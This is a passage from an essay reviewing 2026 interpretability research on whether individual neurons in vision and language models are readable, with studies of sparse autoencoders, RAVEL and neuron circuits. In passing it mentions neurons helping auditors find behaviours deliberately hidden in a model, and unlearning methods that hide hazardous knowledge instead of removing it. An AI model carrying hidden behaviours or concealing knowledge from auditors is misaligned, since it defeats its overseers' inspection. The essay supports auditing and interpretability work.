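Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing extends to something similar, then extends again from there. The things it ends up responding to can look unrelated even though each step was reasonable. In an illustration that 高 describes, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons through training, they had spread to neighboring features.

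An older result offers some independent support. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. The label that best fit each neuron changed for 117 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer. For 109 of these, the old and new concepts shared a similar shape, texture, color or type of object. For example, a neuron for white dogs became a neuron for waterfalls. The other eight showed no clear pattern. However, the similarities were a matter of judgment, and retraining on a new task differs from developing during training on a single task.

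Recursive generalization, if correct, explains why two things share a neuron. This is separate from modularity, because it doesn't make the two things distinguishable. If a neuron is active for both rapeseed flowers and broccoli, an inspector who sees only its activity can't tell which one the image contains. The V-shape reading is better in this respect because it gives the neuron a single attribute, but that attribute may not be the one an inspector needs. For example, detecting V shapes isn't enough to establish whether a system has seen a car.

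Researchers also risk finding a common property after the fact, since almost any two objects share some shape, color or texture. A good interpretation should predict the neuron's response to new images. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to plain drawings of a V and much less to cat faces with a rounded outline. The method in *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), which splits a polysemantic neuron according to the circuits that activate it, could provide another check. Cats and cars should activate a V-shape detector through largely the same circuit. If each activates it through a separate circuit, the neuron probably detects two different features.

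The retrained network also supports a narrower claim than the essay's title. It shows that a network of the same size, trained on the same images, can have readable neurons throughout its last layer. It cannot show that the original network had no superposition, because the architectural changes might have removed it. Gorton's curve detectors come from the original network, so they remain a problem for the view that its neurons were the right units. The narrower claim may still be more useful to someone designing a new system, since it suggests that readable neurons don't require a larger network or special training data.

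Calling a neuron "easily interpretable" is also a judgment, and Cammarata warns against treating any single cleanliness score as precise. A test like Network Dissection's, with labels chosen independently of these neurons and a comparison with rotated layers, would make the 99–100% figure easier to compare with earlier work.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes cautious reactions from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic impression, since researchers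 understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Potts's and Hilton's objections concern what the findings mean for the field more than whether the cat and car neuron detects a V. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay also extends its argument to language models, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges that extension.

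## Neurons and learned features in language models

Cammarata makes the same case for language models in an essay. By 2023, many researchers working on these models had shifted their focus from single neurons to features that a second network learns from the neurons' activity. In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons, partly because it had proved hard to tell whether the learned features were real.

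### What a neuron is in a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from earlier tokens to this list, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then adds the result of a computation on the current token's list alone. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP.

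In the Llama and Qwen models that several of the recent studies use, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream x, with weights g and u, and combines them:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

The neuron then adds h times w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers that is the same for every text. The first sum works as a gate. If it is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and a second sum of 2 or −2 makes h about 5.7 or −5.7. If the first sum is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the same second sums leave h within 0.3 of zero. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, adding either a large positive or a large negative multiple of w. Cammarata calls these the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

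A person can interpret a neuron from its input side, by finding the texts that make h large, or from its output side, by finding how w changes the model's prediction. These two methods can give different answers. Similarly, DC-IGN's light unit could control the lighting through the decoder without reliably measuring it through the encoder.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

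The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, so superposition could not be the only cause.

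Their explanation uses one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, even if A and B have nothing in common. This is a toy case, but it shows that sparse activity does not guarantee modularity when the training objective is next-token prediction.

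Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two more reasons why the field moved on from neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite the activity of a layer as a short list of active features, chosen from a long dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' version, this takes five steps:

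1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activity, x, at each token.
2. Encode it as f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), where Wₑ is a table of weights and b and c are offsets. Each number fᵢ is the strength of one feature.
3. Decode it as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length 1.
4. Adjust both halves to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, the reconstruction error plus a charge for the total strength of the active features.
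5. Name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

A β-VAE compresses an image into a few latent units, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically represents a layer's activations using more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model layer of 512 neurons, and mainly analyzed one with 4,096 features.

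When a layer has more features than neurons, many combinations of features can produce the same activity, and the penalty on total strength determines which one the SAE uses. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: Korean text has the direction (1, 0), web requests (0, 1) and citations (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could represent the activity (0.71, 0.71) as citations at strength 1, or as Korean text and web requests at 0.71 each. The totals are 1 and 1.42, so training favors citations. But a passage that contained Korean text and a web request, each at strength 0.71, would produce the same activity, and the SAE would mislabel it. Sparsity is an inductive bias, as perpendicular effects are for a VAE, and it gives the right answer only if the model's features are sparse enough.

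### Moving Paris to Japan

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot score an SAE the way they score a VAE on dSprites. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with Paris. The SAE encodes the token "Paris", some of its feature strengths are replaced with those of "Tokyo", and the result is decoded back into the model. A training procedure chooses which features to swap. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

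The RAVEL score averages how often the target attribute changes (cause) and how often the other attributes stay the same (isolation). Isolation resembles restrictiveness, the requirement that changing the pose unit changes only the pose. However, RAVEL allows swapping any number of features at once, so a high score shows that some group of features encodes the country, but not that a single feature does.

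Because the score averages effect and isolation, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, with no effect and perfect isolation. Swapping everything about Paris for everything about Tokyo would also score 0.5, because it would change the country every time but would change the language too. A score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than the score of either edit.

### Features that hardly move from random

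Korznikov and colleagues asked how much an SAE has to learn to do well on such tests. They trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, along with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed at theirs. In the third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which limited them to a rotation of about 37°.

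| Version | Variance reconstructed | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of SAE. The near-random version also did well, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, when one language model described each feature and a second used the description to pick out the passages that activated it. In one setting, even directions fixed at random matched the trained ones, at 0.70, in recognizing a topic or a programming language from one feature. With 73,728 features in the dictionary, some will track almost any topic by chance.

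These results are damaging to the tests, but somewhat less damaging to SAEs than the headline comparison implies. In the near-random version, each direction may turn up to 37° from its random starting point, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a random one, so this version could learn a good deal. The two versions with strictly fixed parts are the cleaner control, and on RAVEL they lose roughly half or more of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against the method.

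Researchers also built artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) all reconstructed 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is the more worrying result for someone looking for a rare and dangerous behavior in a model.

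*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the tests in the standard evaluation suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. RAVEL's combined score was among the steadiest, averaging 0.706 over five repeats on the same SAE with a standard deviation of 0.001. A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, however, and Chanin could not check RAVEL on artificial data, where the true features are known, because RAVEL needs facts about real places.

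### Circuits made of neurons

If an SAE is hard to validate, one alternative is to use the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they measured the MLP's output, which sums the contributions h·w from all the neurons. When they measured the activations h instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same behavior. Their explanation is that activation functions favor the neurons' own axes, whereas the summed output has no preferred axes. This also fits the results from the rotated layers of AlexNet.

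Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the model's margin in favor of the right verb. A circuit C is a small set of neurons, and m(C) is the margin when every neuron outside it is held at its average activity. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

which is 1 if the circuit does the whole job by itself. To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated each one's influence as its change in activity between the singular and plural sentence, times the effect of that change on m. With an older way of estimating this effect, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. With a better one, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and the gap closed.

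The researchers also traced how the model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer when adjusted. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

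This is good evidence that some neurons have a specific and understandable effect. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron, since people chose the 23 because they were easy to understand. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One main job

Cammarata's essay addresses the typical neuron. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These results differ greatly from a median of 0 out of 14, but the models, tools and criteria also differed, so the gap does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

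Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a coauthor, so the paper is a fuller statement of the same case, not an independent check. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how much weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a description that covers only the strong activations may be enough for most purposes.

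They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some remained truly polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model guessed the neuron's activity on each token, and these guesses replaced the real activity. Where the neuron was strongly active, this substitution undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

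The 95% figure is the least informative of these. A description as loose as "sports" would distinguish text that activates a baseball-scores neuron from random text very well, and Korznikov and colleagues' near-random features scored 0.88 on a similar test. The 73% figure is better evidence, because a vague description would not predict which tokens make the neuron fire.

### The neuron that adds "John"

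Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, used a tool called the J-lens to translate each neuron's output vector w into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They also report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they offer an improved version of the tool.

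One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs. It responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Both answers include "John" (the program is called John the Ripper), and the neuron makes the model more likely to output that name. An automatically generated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention the name.

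Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which addresses the concern that each layer has its own code.

Because the test only rules out adding unrelated concepts "at once", a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would pass. Looking only at a neuron's output also leaves out what made it fire. The John neuron has a clear effect, which makes it a clean control in the terms used for latent units. But it is a poor reading, because an inspector who sees it fire cannot tell whether the model is processing text about hacking or scripture.

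### Neurons as detectors and controls

In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test both uses. They choose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training anything on labeled examples. Although nobody designed these neurons to detect harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity searches at it, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels.

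Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. Neurons' output directions steered the model about as well as directions from trained methods. This fits Shone and Dunlap's view of a neuron as a steering direction that the model itself applies in certain contexts. They also helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately hidden in a model by comparing each neuron before and after further training. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

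Successfully steering a model toward a concept does not establish that the direction used has only that meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward a third, unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to have such effects, so neurons may not behave the same way. Still, anyone who claims that a neuron stands for one concept should test it at several strengths and in combination with other neurons.

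### What counts as one thing

Cammarata notes that all of these percentages depend on two choices by the researcher. The first is the cutoff between strong and weak activations. A neuron for the ship Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower cutoff increases the number of concepts attributed to it. The second is what counts as one concept, such as whether the same idiom in English and French is one or two. Cammarata's example of a neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" represents one concept if we accept the chain of associations and at least two if we look only at the text. Cammarata considers why things share a neuron more important than the count. For a safety inspector, the count matters more because it determines what they can infer when the neuron fires.

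The choice of texts is a third source of doubt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results were based on and proposes harder ones: patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens that trigger odd behavior, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Image encoders had the same problem, as their well-separated units failed on unfamiliar combinations. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail in the situations that safety work addresses.

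### A smaller share and a larger number

A study by inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

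| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

No person can read 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, even if every one is clear. Arora and colleagues' circuit had 200 neurons, but it only had to account for one grammatical choice, whereas the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions in general. Inspecting neurons may therefore give a manageable answer to a narrow question, but not a readable account of everything the model is doing.

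inneratom-ai also qualifies the original figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left its neurons untouched. Counting those, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router has already sorted to them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it receives, and a study to test the 90% figure directly was still to come.

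A model could have both superposition and neurons that each represent a single feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and compression is far more necessary in the stream. The sizes make this plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each of the 32 layers that write to it has 14,336 neurons, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents a single feature.

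### Modular without being compact

The 2026 studies support something close to modularity, in that a strongly active neuron usually does one thing that a person can describe. They do not support compactness, because Shone and Dunlap found that corrupting a single fact usually means altering many neurons. Most of those neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so the fact is spread out but still readable. This is like storing an angle as a sine and a cosine, except that a fact may involve hundreds of units instead of two.

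Even the modularity is looser than DC-IGN aimed for. A factor of variation such as pose has a value in every image, and a good unit tracks it across its whole range. A language-model neuron is closer to a detector, which provides information when it fires strongly but little otherwise. RAVEL could score neurons and SAE features on the same scale because its swap could exchange neuron activities as easily as feature strengths.

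The lack of compactness limits what an inspector can conclude. With the two-unit code for a face, a zero weight on the lighting unit showed that the alertness score did not depend on the lighting. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model's advice on a loan depends on the applicant's nationality. If a neuron for nationality is strongly active, the inspector has a reason to look further. An inactive neuron is only weak evidence that nationality has no effect, because other neurons may carry the same information, and attention blocks can pass it along without using any MLP neuron.
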